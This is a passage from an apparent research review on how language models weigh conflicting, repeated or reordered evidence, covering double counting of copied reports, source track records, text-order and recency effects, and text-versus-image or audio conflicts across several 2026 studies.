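A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tried this with four models on 2,976 cases. The instructions stated how dependent the reports were, along with the other settings, so every case had an exact answer. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers got much worse. The average squared distance from the exact probability rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The rule itself produces almost the same error, so both models must have been very nearly right without the instruction.

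GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction against double counting in only 165 of the 744 cases, yet its answers improved. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. How often a model follows this instruction is therefore a poor measure of whether it weighs the evidence correctly, because the rule is exactly right only for copies.

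Listing the reports by source, without an instruction to discount any of them, made no detectable difference in the preregistered comparison. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) studies a less tidy case. According to Shao and colleagues, its grouped records are partial copies that also contain complementary details. Counting such a group once would remove the repetition, but some of the evidence would go with it. (Invented disputes between witnesses, the subject of the next section, also vary whether reports share an origin.)

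**Training on copies and new observations.** Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tried to remove the effect of repetition by training. Their transcripts identify which reports pass on an earlier observation and which contain a new one. Ordinary training rewards a model for matching the exact probability on each transcript. Their method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training, also compares the model's answers across transcripts. It penalizes the model if its answer changes when a report is passed on or when two observations switch places, or if a new observation has the wrong effect after a string of repeats.

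Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, were each trained with and without the added penalties. After eight repeats of the same evidence, the ordinarily trained models had drifted by 4.4 and 4.8 decibans, enough to take a probability from 50% to about 73% or 75%. With the penalties, they drifted by only 0.4 and 0.5 decibans, and their error in responding to new observations was 41% and 44% lower.

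A model could also avoid drift by ignoring everything after the first report, so Huang and colleagues compared copies with new observations that had the same author and displayed outcome. On a scale where 1 means the model distinguishes the two as much as it should, the ordinarily trained models scored 0.03 and 0.07. The added penalties raised the scores to 0.78 and 0.77.

Along with the improvement, the average error of the stated probabilities, measured as their divergence from the exact ones, rose slightly, from 0.0215 to 0.0237 for Qwen and from 0.0280 to 0.0292 for Phi. Both increases were well within the margin of 0.02 that Huang and colleagues had fixed beforehand. They were concentrated in cases whose starting probabilities and records of source accuracy differed from those in training. The method also used 13 versions of each training case, while ordinary training used 7. None of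 the three main measures isolates the effect of order, so they don't show how much the penalty for switching two observations helped. The models also received an explicit account of where each report came from, which real conversations seldom provide.

### Why later evidence might count more

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a formula for what happens when a model that already favours one answer receives a message proposing another:

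new log-odds = λ × old log-odds + weight of the message

Under Bayes' rule, λ, the weight a model gives its earlier view, is 1. Kawada and Kellis measured λ between 0.20 and 0.65 in arithmetic tests on nine models, so the models gave up part of their earlier view as soon as a message arrived. They kept more of it when the message came from a user than when a software tool supplied the same value.

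One example is the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, with a faulty calculator that reports 137. Suppose a model starts with odds of 8 to 1 for 127 over 137, or +9 decibans, and the calculator's report counts for 6 decibans toward 137. A Bayesian would end at +3 and keep 127. With λ = 0.4, the starting 9 decibans shrink to 3.6, the total is 3.6 − 6 = −2.4, and the model switches to 137. Being able to check the answer may not help. In some logic problems, models that had correctly judged a proposed answer to be invalid still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time.

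Applying the formula to two messages in turn gives

final log-odds = λ² × starting log-odds + λ × first message + second message

The formula gives later evidence more weight (recency) when λ is below 1, as with the clerk who halves everything read so far (λ = 0.5), and earlier evidence more weight (primacy) when λ is above 1. When λ is below 1, it also implies that two messages on the same side move the model by less than the sum of their separate effects. Kawada and Kellis report order effects and this shortfall when evidence arrives in sequence.

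The prediction of recency assumes that the model forms an answer after each message and carries it forward with the same discount every time. A model may not necessarily do this when it reads a list of results in a single prompt. If it did, even at λ = 0.65 a result listed first of ten would lose 98% of its weight by the end of the list. But four of the seven models in the biology probe gave the result slightly more weight when it came first than when it came later, which no discount on earlier evidence can produce.

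## Conflicting witnesses: source record against text order

Suppose a clerk has conflicting statements about an accident from a neighbour and the van driver's colleague. If the neighbour was right about seven of the last eight accidents she reported, and the colleague about four of his last eight, the clerk has a reason to believe the neighbour, regardless of which statement is on top of the pile.

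In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues test whether language models act on such reasons. They wrote 500 fictional cases, set in places such as libraries, hotels and warehouses, and ran 13 models on them. Each case takes 48 separate requests. In 28, the model answers questions about the file's contents. In 18, it chooses between two possible states of affairs, and in the last 2 it makes the same kind of choice after a trusted check has settled which is true.

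In one case, a reference binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00. Later, one source reports that it is in the upper cabinet, and another reports that it is in the lower one. The file also contains eight earlier reports from each source, with the results of checks on them. The model has to choose which cabinet the evidence better supports as the binder's location at 14:00.

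### Exchanging two track records

In the first version of the file, the upper-cabinet source was right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the lower-cabinet source in 4 of 8, no better than a coin. In the second version, the two records change places and everything else stays the same. Let y₁ be 1 if the model chooses the lower cabinet in the first version and 0 if it chooses the upper one, and let y₂ be the same for the second version. Then

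swap effect = 100 × average of (y₂ − y₁) over all cases

A case adds 1 to the sum if the model's choice changes to follow the better record, 0 if the choice doesn't change, and −1 if it changes in the wrong direction. The result is in percentage points.

A model could fail this test because it did not identify which source had the better record. Zhang and colleagues therefore give it the same file in a separate request and ask which source had the higher proportion of correct reports. The table and the figures below cover the 300 most tightly matched cases, except for figures on the experiments with added text.

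| Model | Identifies the better source | Swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol identify the better source about equally well, but exchanging the records changed none of Qwen's choices and all of GPT-6 Sol's. Resampling the cases at random gave an interval from 0.0 to 0.0 for Qwen, which would be very unlikely if even two choices had changed, so its zero does not come from opposite changes cancelling out.

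The Qwen models recognise the sources' records less accurately than they first appear to. In a follow-up, Qwen3.8-27B gave the correct number of accurate reports for both sources only 36% of the time, and it almost never recognised when the two records were equally good. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this inaccuracy explained the record's lack of influence by adding the exact counts to the file. The swap effect rose from 0.3 to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.7 to 23.0 in Qwen3.6-27B, but stayed at 0.0 in Qwen3.8-27B.

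The comparison between companies is also uneven because the Qwen models had to answer without reasoning first, while the commercial models ran with their providers' usual settings. Reasoning helped Qwen3.8-27B with the coin tosses, so it might help here too.

**Is ignoring the record a mistake?** Before the trusted check, no case has a uniquely correct answer, and a careful judge could have a swap effect of zero. By the rule for coin tosses, a source that was right in 7 of 8 reports has an estimated accuracy of 8/10, so its report shifts the odds by a factor of 4, or 6 decibans. The source with 4 of 8 has an estimated accuracy of 5/10, so its report doesn't change the odds. Suppose binders seldom move, and the odds are 9 to 1 that this one is still where the 10:00 record put it. If the better source reports that it has moved, those odds fall to 9 to 4, which is still a 69% probability that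 it stayed. If the better source reports that it hasn't moved, they rise to 36 to 1. A judge who gives the sources' records their exact weight therefore concludes both times that the binder stayed.

Another part of the benchmark weakens this defence for Qwen3.8-27B. In it, both sources report the same value, and either both have good records or both are at chance. Two good, independent sources together provide 12 decibans of evidence, enough to overcome odds of 9 to 1, while two sources at chance provide none. Changing the records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by −0.2. A higher swap effect is not automatically better, though, because it measures how often the records decide a choice. A judge that always followed the better source, however slight its advantage and however strong the other evidence, would also score 100.

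The cases are artificial, with neat records and only two possible answers. Zhang and colleagues used more natural language in 80 of them, and the models still differed, with swap effects of 0.0 for Qwen3.8-27B and 100.0 for GPT-6 Sol. But they wrote those cases too, so the results don't show how the models would handle real files.

### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

Other experiments have found the same gap between what a model can identify and what influences its answer. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the central condition, one source disagreed with the rest and supported its figure with a plausible method and statistics that were either valid or impossible. For example, one impossible 95% confidence interval was 0.06 percentage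 points wide for a sample of 2,400, when the interval for a figure near 50% would normally be about 4 points wide.

They measure the dissenter's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's figure − average of the others)

which is 0 if the model sides with the others and 1 if it adopts the dissenter's figure. In one trial the others put retention at about 82% and the dissenter at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked in its reasoning that the interval was suspiciously narrow, then settled on an estimate of 52 to 55%, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

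Averaged over the three subjects tested, the dissenter's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.48 and 0.58. When the models reviewed the retention claim by itself, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the marketing example, however, none caught the impossible figure in more than 23% of reviews, so the failure there was partly that the models didn't recognise the error. They also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so a separate review is a poor way to filter out invalid claims.

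Telling the models exactly which statistical checks to make lowered their trust in valid statistics as well as impossible ones, but two models also separated the two much more clearly than before. With the checklist, the dissenter's influence on Opus 4.5 fell to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible and 0.50 when they were valid. On GPT-5.4 it fell to 0.26 and 0.54. Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket scepticism, which is too harsh for these two models, though both did become overcautious about good evidence.

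A model's stated view of which source is more credible can contradict its choices between them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's nationality. They attributed each table to an invented source and presented every pair in both orders. The models generally sided with government agencies over newspapers, and with newspapers over private individuals and social media users. In a separate request, Schuster and colleagues asked the models which of two sources was more credible. The stated preference matched the choices in 139 of 195 combinations of model and type of source, and contradicted them in 38. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B sided with younger people when facts conflicted but rated older people as more credible when asked.

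### When it happened and where it appears

Zhang and colleagues also vary the time of an event independently of its place in the text. The trusted record always describes 10:00, and the reports contradict it. In half of the requests the reports describe 08:00, which makes them out of date, and in the other half they describe 12:00. In both cases, the reports come either before or after the trusted record in the text.

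The event-time effect is how much more often the model chooses the reported value when the reports describe 12:00 instead of 08:00. The text-order effect is how much more often it chooses that value when the reports come first instead of last, so a negative figure means the model favors whatever comes later in the text.

| Model | Event-time effect (points) | Text-order effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
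| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.2 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 58.0 | +5.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8 | −0.2 |

GPT-6 Sol followed the clock almost perfectly. Qwen3.5-27B responded about equally to the clock and to text order, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B leaned toward what came first in the text.

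Qwen3.5-27B's published text-order effect was −49.3 points for the 08:00 reports and −38.0 points for the 12:00 reports. Because shares must lie between 0% and 100%, effects this large, together with the event-time effect, leave only a narrow range for how often the model chose the reported value in each of the four conditions.

| | Reports first in the text | Reports last in the text |
|---|---|---|
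| Reports describe 08:00 | 0–4% | 49–53% |
| Reports describe 12:00 | 58–62% | 96–100% |

In the top row the trusted record is more recent than the reports, so the evidence clearly favours the record. The model was almost always right when the outdated reports came first, but wrong about half the time when they came last, so text order affected its judgement even when the evidence was clear. GPT-5.4 handled these clear cases better, with a text-order effect of only −1.7 points. Its effect was −26.0 points when the reports were the latest news, but there a judge might reasonably hesitate between a trusted record and newer, unverified reports.

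Claude Opus 4.7's text-order effect for the 08:00 reports averaged −1.3 points, with an interval from −7.3 to +4.7. Each case can contribute only −1, 0 or +1, so an interval that wide implies that the choice changed with the order in roughly 28% of the 300 cases. The average is near zero because the changes went almost as often in one direction as in the other. Some or all of them could be random variation between runs, which can't be checked because the published reruns of identical requests cover only three Qwen models. GPT-6 Sol's interval for the same test runs from 0.0 to 0.0, so its choices did not change with the order.

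*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) similarly reports that both source information and text order influenced open models. Most of the models followed a more recent date more consistently than a statement that one source was more reliable, and they generally did better when the most recent source also came later in the prompt.

### Two reports, one origin

Zhang and colleagues change the reports in steps to test whether models discount a witness who only repeats another. First, one messenger passes on an original record. Then the same messenger repeats it. Next, instead of that repeat, a second messenger passes on the same record. In the last step, the second messenger passes on an independent record. The table shows how much each step changed the share of choices for the reported value.

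| Model | Same messenger repeats it | Second messenger, same origin | Second messenger, separate origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |

GPT-5.4 comes closest to what is expected of a careful judge, since only the separate origin made much difference. Claude Opus 4.7 gave noticeable credit for repetition alone. GPT-6 Sol became less likely to accept a report when the same messenger repeated it, although repetition is not evidence against a report. Unlike the exact-answer tests by Shao and colleagues, this test has no correct figure for the last column, so a larger number there is not necessarily better.

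GPT-6 Sol's 42.3 points seem to conflict with another result from the same benchmark. In the part where both sources have good records or both are at chance, the reports also come from either one origin or two, and that difference in origin moved its choices by only 0.7 points. Most of the contrast follows from arithmetic. The track records alone moved its choices by 94.3 points, so it accepted the reported value almost always when the records were good and almost never when they were at chance. Its choices were therefore a total of 5.7 points short of the two extremes, and the effect of origin, averaged over both kinds of record, can't exceed that amount. Even a model strongly influenced by shared origins would show little effect of them in this design, because the track records had already decided the answer.

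Copied news reports are common enough to matter in practice. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles and found near-copies from other outlets for 18.9% of them. They then asked language models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, each supported by one report or by several identical ones from different invented outlets. Giving the models three copies instead of one report raised the share of claims accepted as true from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 (the 3B version) and from 21% to 90% for Microsoft's phi4, both of which are small or older models. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the reports were almost the only evidence they had.

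Llama 3.2 was responding to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Phi4 accepted 62% in that condition, so it was also responding to the repetition itself. Acceptance fell to 44% and 50% with ten copies, so adding copies did not always increase it.

A note that the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either of these judges, but Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76% of the claims after three copies without the note to accepting none with it. Three reprints are worth as much as one report, and the same model had accepted 64% of the claims after one report, so it counted the story slightly too much without the note and not at all with it. The requirement to answer true or false probably explains most of this inconsistency. When the model could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of the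 claims after one report and for all of them after three copies with the note, which is nearly consistent.

The layout of a file can also make one source look like several. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept the same 160 words of evidence in the same order and changed only whether they appeared as one record or four. In four small open models, splitting a text from one source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging texts from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Extra headings and labels don't explain this, because four filled slots still had more influence than one in a control where every version had the same six slots and the same total length, and only the number of filled slots varied.

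Schuster and colleagues also found, using tables, that repeating a claim swayed models far more than adding a second source for it. When two social media users contradicted a government agency, the models' preference shifted toward the users by an average of 34 points if their identical claims appeared in two separate tables, but by only 6 if one table named both users as its sources. Printing a single user's table twice shifted the preference by 30 points.

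Telling models to assess the sources and disregard repetition reduced its effect but seldom restored their original preference for the government agency. Training helped more. Schuster and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition on the model's choice between the agency and the user from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The training examples included neither government agencies nor users as sources.

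### Restating the facts and adding a rule

A source record that has no influence in one layout may gain some in another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by inserting extra text just before the final question, in all 500 cases and on three Qwen models. There were five conditions:

- the original file, with nothing added;
- filler, consisting of source labels and organisational text with no relevant facts;
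- a restatement in prose of the facts about each source, its record, the quality and origin of its evidence, and the time of the event;
- a ledger with the same facts, arranged by source;
- the ledger followed by a general rule for weighing evidence.

Under the rule, the model should consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. It should not treat reports with the same origin as corroborating each other, or decide by text order alone. The rule does not favour either answer. Each cell below lists the swap effect first and the text-order effect second.

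| Added text | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 / −41.8 | 4.6 / −26.7 | 0.4 / +16.7 |
| Filler | 0.2 / −16.0 | 0.8 / −11.7 | 0.6 / +34.9 |
| Restated facts | 25.6 / −6.6 | 13.6 / −3.3 | 0.2 / +26.4 |
| Ledger | 25.2 / −2.1 | 17.8 / −2.2 | 0.2 / +26.5 |
| Ledger and rule | 64.4 / −1.7 | 65.0 / −1.4 | 0.6 / +26.1 |

Restating the facts made the track records affect the two 27B models' judgments, and the rule made this effect much larger, adding 39.2 and 47.2 points. Arranging the same facts as a ledger made no clear difference to the swap effect. The models could use the records when instructed to, which suggests that their earlier failure to do so was not a fixed inability.

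The filler contained nothing useful, yet it reduced the text-order effect from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 26.7 to 11.7 points in Qwen3.6-27B. The swap effect did not rise in either model, so the drop in the order effect does not by itself show that the filler taught the models to weigh evidence better.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the same filler doubled the order effect. Zhang and colleagues compare the sizes of the effects without their direction, which makes the models appear to respond in opposite ways. With the signs kept, all three models moved 15 to 26 points toward what came first. A simple explanation is that the models give extra weight to whatever comes right before the question, and the filler took that place from the last block of evidence. This would shrink a lean toward later text and enlarge a lean toward earlier text. The experiment is also close to the filler test that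 Bessis and colleagues proposed for the Polish court cases.

Restating the facts weakened the effect of a separate origin in all three models, from 59.4 to 44.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Adding the rule to the ledger raised that model's separate-origin effect to 73.4 points but lowered its event-time effect from 82.3 to 70.5, perhaps because the rule gave it more considerations to balance. These choices had no correct answers, so the figures don't show which combination was best. Accuracy on the cases where a trusted check had established the answer would not have revealed these differences, because all three models were right every time under all five conditions.

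Qwen3.5-9B's swap effect never exceeded 0.6 points, even with the rule. The model did follow the part of the rule about shared origins, as its response to a separate origin rose from 36.2 points with the ledger alone to 58.2 with the rule. The explicit warning about text order barely changed its lean toward the earlier text, which was 26.5 points without the warning and 26.1 with it.

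## Text against images, speech and numbers: order mistaken for preference

The conflicting sources discussed so far were all written. Multimodal models also accept images or sound recordings, so they may have to choose between a written description and a photograph that contradicts it. Several studies conclude that these models rely more on text than on images or sound. That conclusion is justified only if the researchers separated the effect of the type of evidence from the effect of its position in the prompt.

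Suppose a neighbour writes that a van was white, but a photograph shows a grey one. A researcher gives a model 100 cases like this, always with the statement first and the photograph second, and the model's answer matches the photograph in 60. The model may give photographs more weight than text, or it may favour whatever comes second. A researcher who always put the photograph first might find that the same model's answer matches it in only 20 cases, and report blind trust in text. The table compares this model, A, with two others.

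| Model | Photograph last | Photograph first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% |

All three models seem to prefer photographs when the photograph comes last. Averaging the results from the two orders reverses that preference in model A and removes it in model B, so only model C actually prefers photographs.

In the two-number model from the swap test, m is the preference for the photograph over the text and r is the lean toward the later item. The log-odds of choosing the photograph are m + r when it comes last and m − r when it comes first. For model A, m ≈ −0.49 and r ≈ 0.90. Without the lean, A would choose the photograph 38% of the time.

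### Preferences that reverse in real models

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, found such reversals in real models. They gave 13 models two passages that supported different wrong answers to a factual question, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. They tested each passage in both formats, so its wording could not favour either one. The table shows how often four of the models followed the picture, as a share of the answers that followed either passage. The shares come from the published gaps for ConflictQA, a set of questions with machine-written passages.

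| Model | Picture first | Picture last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16% | 87% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 9% | 7% |

Claude preferred the picture and LLaVA the text, whatever the order. Qwen had almost no preference (m ≈ 0.1) but leaned strongly toward the later passage (r ≈ 1.8), so it would have appeared to clearly prefer text if tested only with the text second, and pictures if tested only with the picture second. GPT-5.4 did prefer the picture, but when the picture came first, its lean toward the later passage hid this almost completely. Eight of the 13 models changed which format they favored when the order changed. Six did so on a second dataset, where the two passages were nearly identical apart from the answer.

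Testing in one order can also make a remedy look better than it is. Lee and colleagues trained the Qwen model to prefer the true answer over one from a misleading picture. The share of its answers that followed the picture fell from 16% to 6% when the picture came first, but only from 84% to 83% when it came last. In the two-number model, m (the preference for pictures over text) fell from about 0 to −0.6, while r (the advantage of coming last) rose from 1.7 to 2.2. The training gave Qwen a preference for text but did not make it less sensitive to order.

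### Moving the evidence and nothing else

*Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used natural photographs and real speech. In one illustration, a recording puts tomorrow's meeting at 9 a.m., but the user's message puts it at 8. Unlike the witness cases, these conflicts have a correct answer, because the instructions tell the model to answer from the attachment.

The researchers took 240 items from each of two image collections and two speech collections, and wrote a description for each that got one relevant fact wrong, such as the colour of a cup or what a speaker wanted done. The instructions always came before the attachment and the description, and the question always came after them, but the researchers swapped the order of the attachment and the description. Each question had two possible answers, labelled A and B, and the researchers swapped these labels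 too. The table shows how often six small open models chose the answer that matched the attachment, for one image collection (the first three rows) and one speech collection.

| Model | Attachment alone | Attachment first | Attachment last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.5% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| Idefics3-8B | 89.6% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.5% | 23.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 98.1% | 20.2% | 47.7% |
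| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 99.4% | 42.7% | 53.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 97.9% | 27.3% | 53.3% |

Across all four collections, putting the attachment last raised this share by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. The average change in log-odds ranged from about 2 to 21 decibans. In three of the twelve combinations of model and collection, reversing the order changed which source the model followed more often. In the other nine, the model followed the same source more often in both orders, though by different margins.

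Pixtral's preference also depended on the image collection. It mostly followed the text in the collection shown above, but in the other it followed the image 61.7% of the time when the image came first and 75.8% when it came last. So even an average over both orders shows a model's preference only on the material tested.

Li and colleagues also tried descriptions unrelated to the question. With these, moving the attachment last changed its share by between −2.1 and +5.8 points, and they conclude that the conflict itself accounts for most of the shift. Percentage points exaggerate the difference between conflicting and unrelated text, because the models were already right about 80 to 99% of the time with unrelated text and had little room to improve. For Qwen2-Audio on the commands in the table, the shift was 27.5 points with conflicting text and 5.8 with unrelated text. In log-odds, these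 are 5.6 and 3.9 decibans, so much of this model's shift may not depend on a conflict. For Qwen2.5-VL, the shifts are 3.2 and 0.7 decibans, which fits their conclusion better.

The effect survived several changes to the test:

- An explicit instruction to prioritise the image in a conflict left 89 to 145% of the original effect in the vision models.
- Stronger instructions to follow the speech increased Qwen2-Audio's shift, from 22.5 points with neutral wording to 34.6 with the strongest.
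- When the same model answered in its own words instead of choosing a letter, the shift was 33.3 points.
- Filler between the two sources enlarged the effect in five of six combinations and reduced it in the sixth.

A general tendency to favour later text may still explain part of this effect. When Li and colleagues replaced the image with a correct description and swapped the order of the two texts, the effect of the swap ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points. In every combination, the vision models favoured the image more when it came last, but they did not all favour the later of two texts.

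### Two earlier evaluations, re-examined

These results seem to contradict *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten vision-language models and reported "blind faith in text". The paper varied the order of text and image for one model, Phi-3.5, which relied more on the text when the text came first, so the image did not benefit from coming last.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran this test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They then noticed that the image had swapped places with a block that contained the task instructions and a warning that the text might be wrong, along with the description. When they kept the instructions and the warning in front of both sources, the effect of moving the image last went from −28.6 to +9.5 points on the same examples. This comparison is the best evidence that the placement of the instructions had reversed the result, because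 nothing else differed.

Li and colleagues also re-examined the benchmark that *When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) had used to report a strong text bias in audio models. Qwen2-Audio, for example, answered 87.5% of questions about sounds correctly from the recording alone, but only 1.5% when a false description accompanied it. The benchmark always put the audio before the text. The table gives the accuracy Li and colleagues measured in both orders.

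| Test | Attachment first | Attachment last |
|---|---|---|
| Images, original instructions | 42.6% | 28.9% |
| Images, fixed instructions and no warning | 14.9% | 32.6% |
| Questions about sounds | 1.4% | 18.4% |
| Emotion in speech | 0.0% | 15.1% |
| Vocal sounds such as coughs | 12.7% | 64.0% |

For vocal sounds, the model nearly always followed the text in the original order but mostly followed the recording when the order was reversed. In the other rows, the model favours the text over the attachment in both orders. Re-examination therefore corrects the claim about which order favours images, but much of the reported text bias remains. Some of that bias may arise because the model recognises audio poorly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-Audio recognised the emotion only 41.8% of the time when given no text.

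The wording of the false descriptions may matter too. Li and colleagues made theirs by hand, while Deng and colleagues, in *Words or Vision*, had GPT-4o write descriptions that would lead to a completely wrong answer. Both sets of questions came from the same collection, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B followed the image in 70 to 85% of cases with the handmade descriptions and in 15 to 33% with those from GPT-4o. The two sets of examples also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

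Accuracy can depend on whether an image comes before or after the question. Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, gave seven open models, including Idefics3-8B, questions from six datasets and varied the position of a single image in the prompt. The prompts contained no conflicting description. Moving the image from the start of the prompt to just before the question changed 4.2% of answers and left accuracy at about 71%. Moving it to the very end, after the answer options, changed 41.0% of answers and cut accuracy to 52.2%. One possible reason is that these models process the prompt from left to right, so they reach the question and options before the image. Li and colleagues always put the question last, so even their later images came before it, and "later is better" is too simple a summary of their results.

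### A written summary against numbers

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, seven small open models had to predict whether a risk score would be above or below 0.5 in the next minute. They received recent readings and a written summary that pointed to the opposite answer. In each of the experiment's four settings, the source that pointed to the correct answer came first in half of the tests and last in the other half.

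| Setting | Which source is correct |
|---|---|
| No other cue | The text or the numbers, equally often |
| Time | The more recent source |
| Reliability | The source without missing or corrupted data |
| Forecast | The readings or summary, against a forecasting tool |

Without another cue, the four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, while Llama and Mistral relied more on the text, perhaps because they read the numbers less accurately. Gemma was the most balanced. As already noted for the more recent source, whichever source came last generally had an advantage in all four settings. The forecasts lowered scores the most. Several models scored near zero when the correct readings or summary came first and the false forecast last, and improved substantially when the order was reversed.

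In the setting without a cue, "accuracy" measures only which source the model prefers, because nothing in the prompt indicates which source is right. A model that always follows the numbers, for example, is correct whenever the numbers are.

The same setting also can't support the paper's finding that text benefits much more than numbers from coming last. Suppose a model follows the text 10% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes last. Since there are only two answers, it follows the numbers 60% of the time when they come first and 90% when they come last. The text's share quadruples and the numbers' share grows by only half, but both rise by 30 points because both gains come from comparing the same two layouts.

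Most of the models follow dates more consistently than signs of reliability, but this finding is also less general than it looks. The researchers made the numbers unreliable by deleting half of the readings, though the rest were still informative. In one example, a machine's last visible readings are 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16, while the summary describes a high and worrying risk. The experiment was designed so that the summary is correct, but a careful reader might well trust the readings instead. The forecasts also had an advantage, because they gave a figure for the exact minute in question and the prompt gave no reason to distrust the tool. Stronger signs of unreliability might have influenced the models more.

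### Crossing order with kind

To show that a model prefers images to text, an experiment therefore has to test both mixed orders, text then image and image then text, and keep everything else the same. Averaging the results over the two orders measures the preference, and the difference between them measures the order effect. But these two layouts cannot show whether coming last helps an image more than it helps a text, for the same reason as with the numbers. Measuring that interaction between order and kind takes two more layouts, one with two texts and one with two images.

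Suppose that, in log-odds, coming last instead of first is worth u to a text and v to an image. The later of two texts then has an advantage of u, and the later of two images an advantage of v. In a mixed pair, moving the image from first to last raises its log-odds over the text by u + v, because the image gains v and the text loses u. Mixed pairs give only this sum, so the researcher needs pairs of the same kind to estimate u and v separately, report the interaction, v − u, and check whether u + v matches the change measured in mixed pairs.

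In Lee and colleagues' data, swapping the order of a text and a picture shifted Qwen2.5-VL-7B's log-odds by about 3.6. The imbalance was only about 0.2 in the control with two texts and about 0.1 in the control with two pictures. If these controls compare the earlier item with the later one, as a control for order should, then the model's order effect came almost entirely from mixing the two formats, and a test with two texts would have missed it.

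A control in which both sources are the same kind can also show whether a preference is about the kind of evidence. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, told models to trust a recording over a conflicting transcript, then repeated the test with the recording replaced by its own transcript. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the wrong text in 16.6% of cases with the recording and 1.6% with the transcript. For GPT-4o, the figures were 23.2% and 0.9%. The models could evidently follow the instruction when both sources were text. Changing the order of the two transcripts changed the results by at most 0.3%, but Qwen's behaviour with pictures shows that the effect of order may not be so small when the evidence is mixed.

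The sources also need to be equally legible in every layout. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) reports that when the researchers degraded an image, accuracy on the image alone fell gradually, but with conflicting text the models switched sharply from the image to the text. A constant loss of weight on the image could produce this pattern, because the same loss changes more answers when the text nearly balances the image.

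None of these experiments explains what inside the model makes order matter. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* measured only the probabilities of the two answers. Li and colleagues also compared attention, a measure of how much each part of the input feeds into later computation, on 20 examples. The warning from *Words or Vision* changed the pattern of attention, but that doesn't show that this change altered the answers. Li and colleagues leave open whether the cause is how the model represents images and sound, encodes position, directs attention or produces the answer.

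Two experiments give clues to why models prefer one kind of evidence. When Lee and colleagues prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, Qwen's slight preference for pictures became a preference for text about as strong as LLaVA's. Billa found that a model followed the text more when only the part that feeds it audio was trained, and less when the language model itself was trained. Neither experiment tested why models favor later evidence.

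## The same answer in another style, label or rating scale

In a rewriting test, unlike the experiments on order, the experimenter changes the wording of the evidence and tries to keep the substance. They take two answers that a judge has already compared, alter one feature of one answer's presentation, such as its layout or tone, and ask the judge to compare the pair again. The reversal rate is the share of pairs for which the judge changes its choice.

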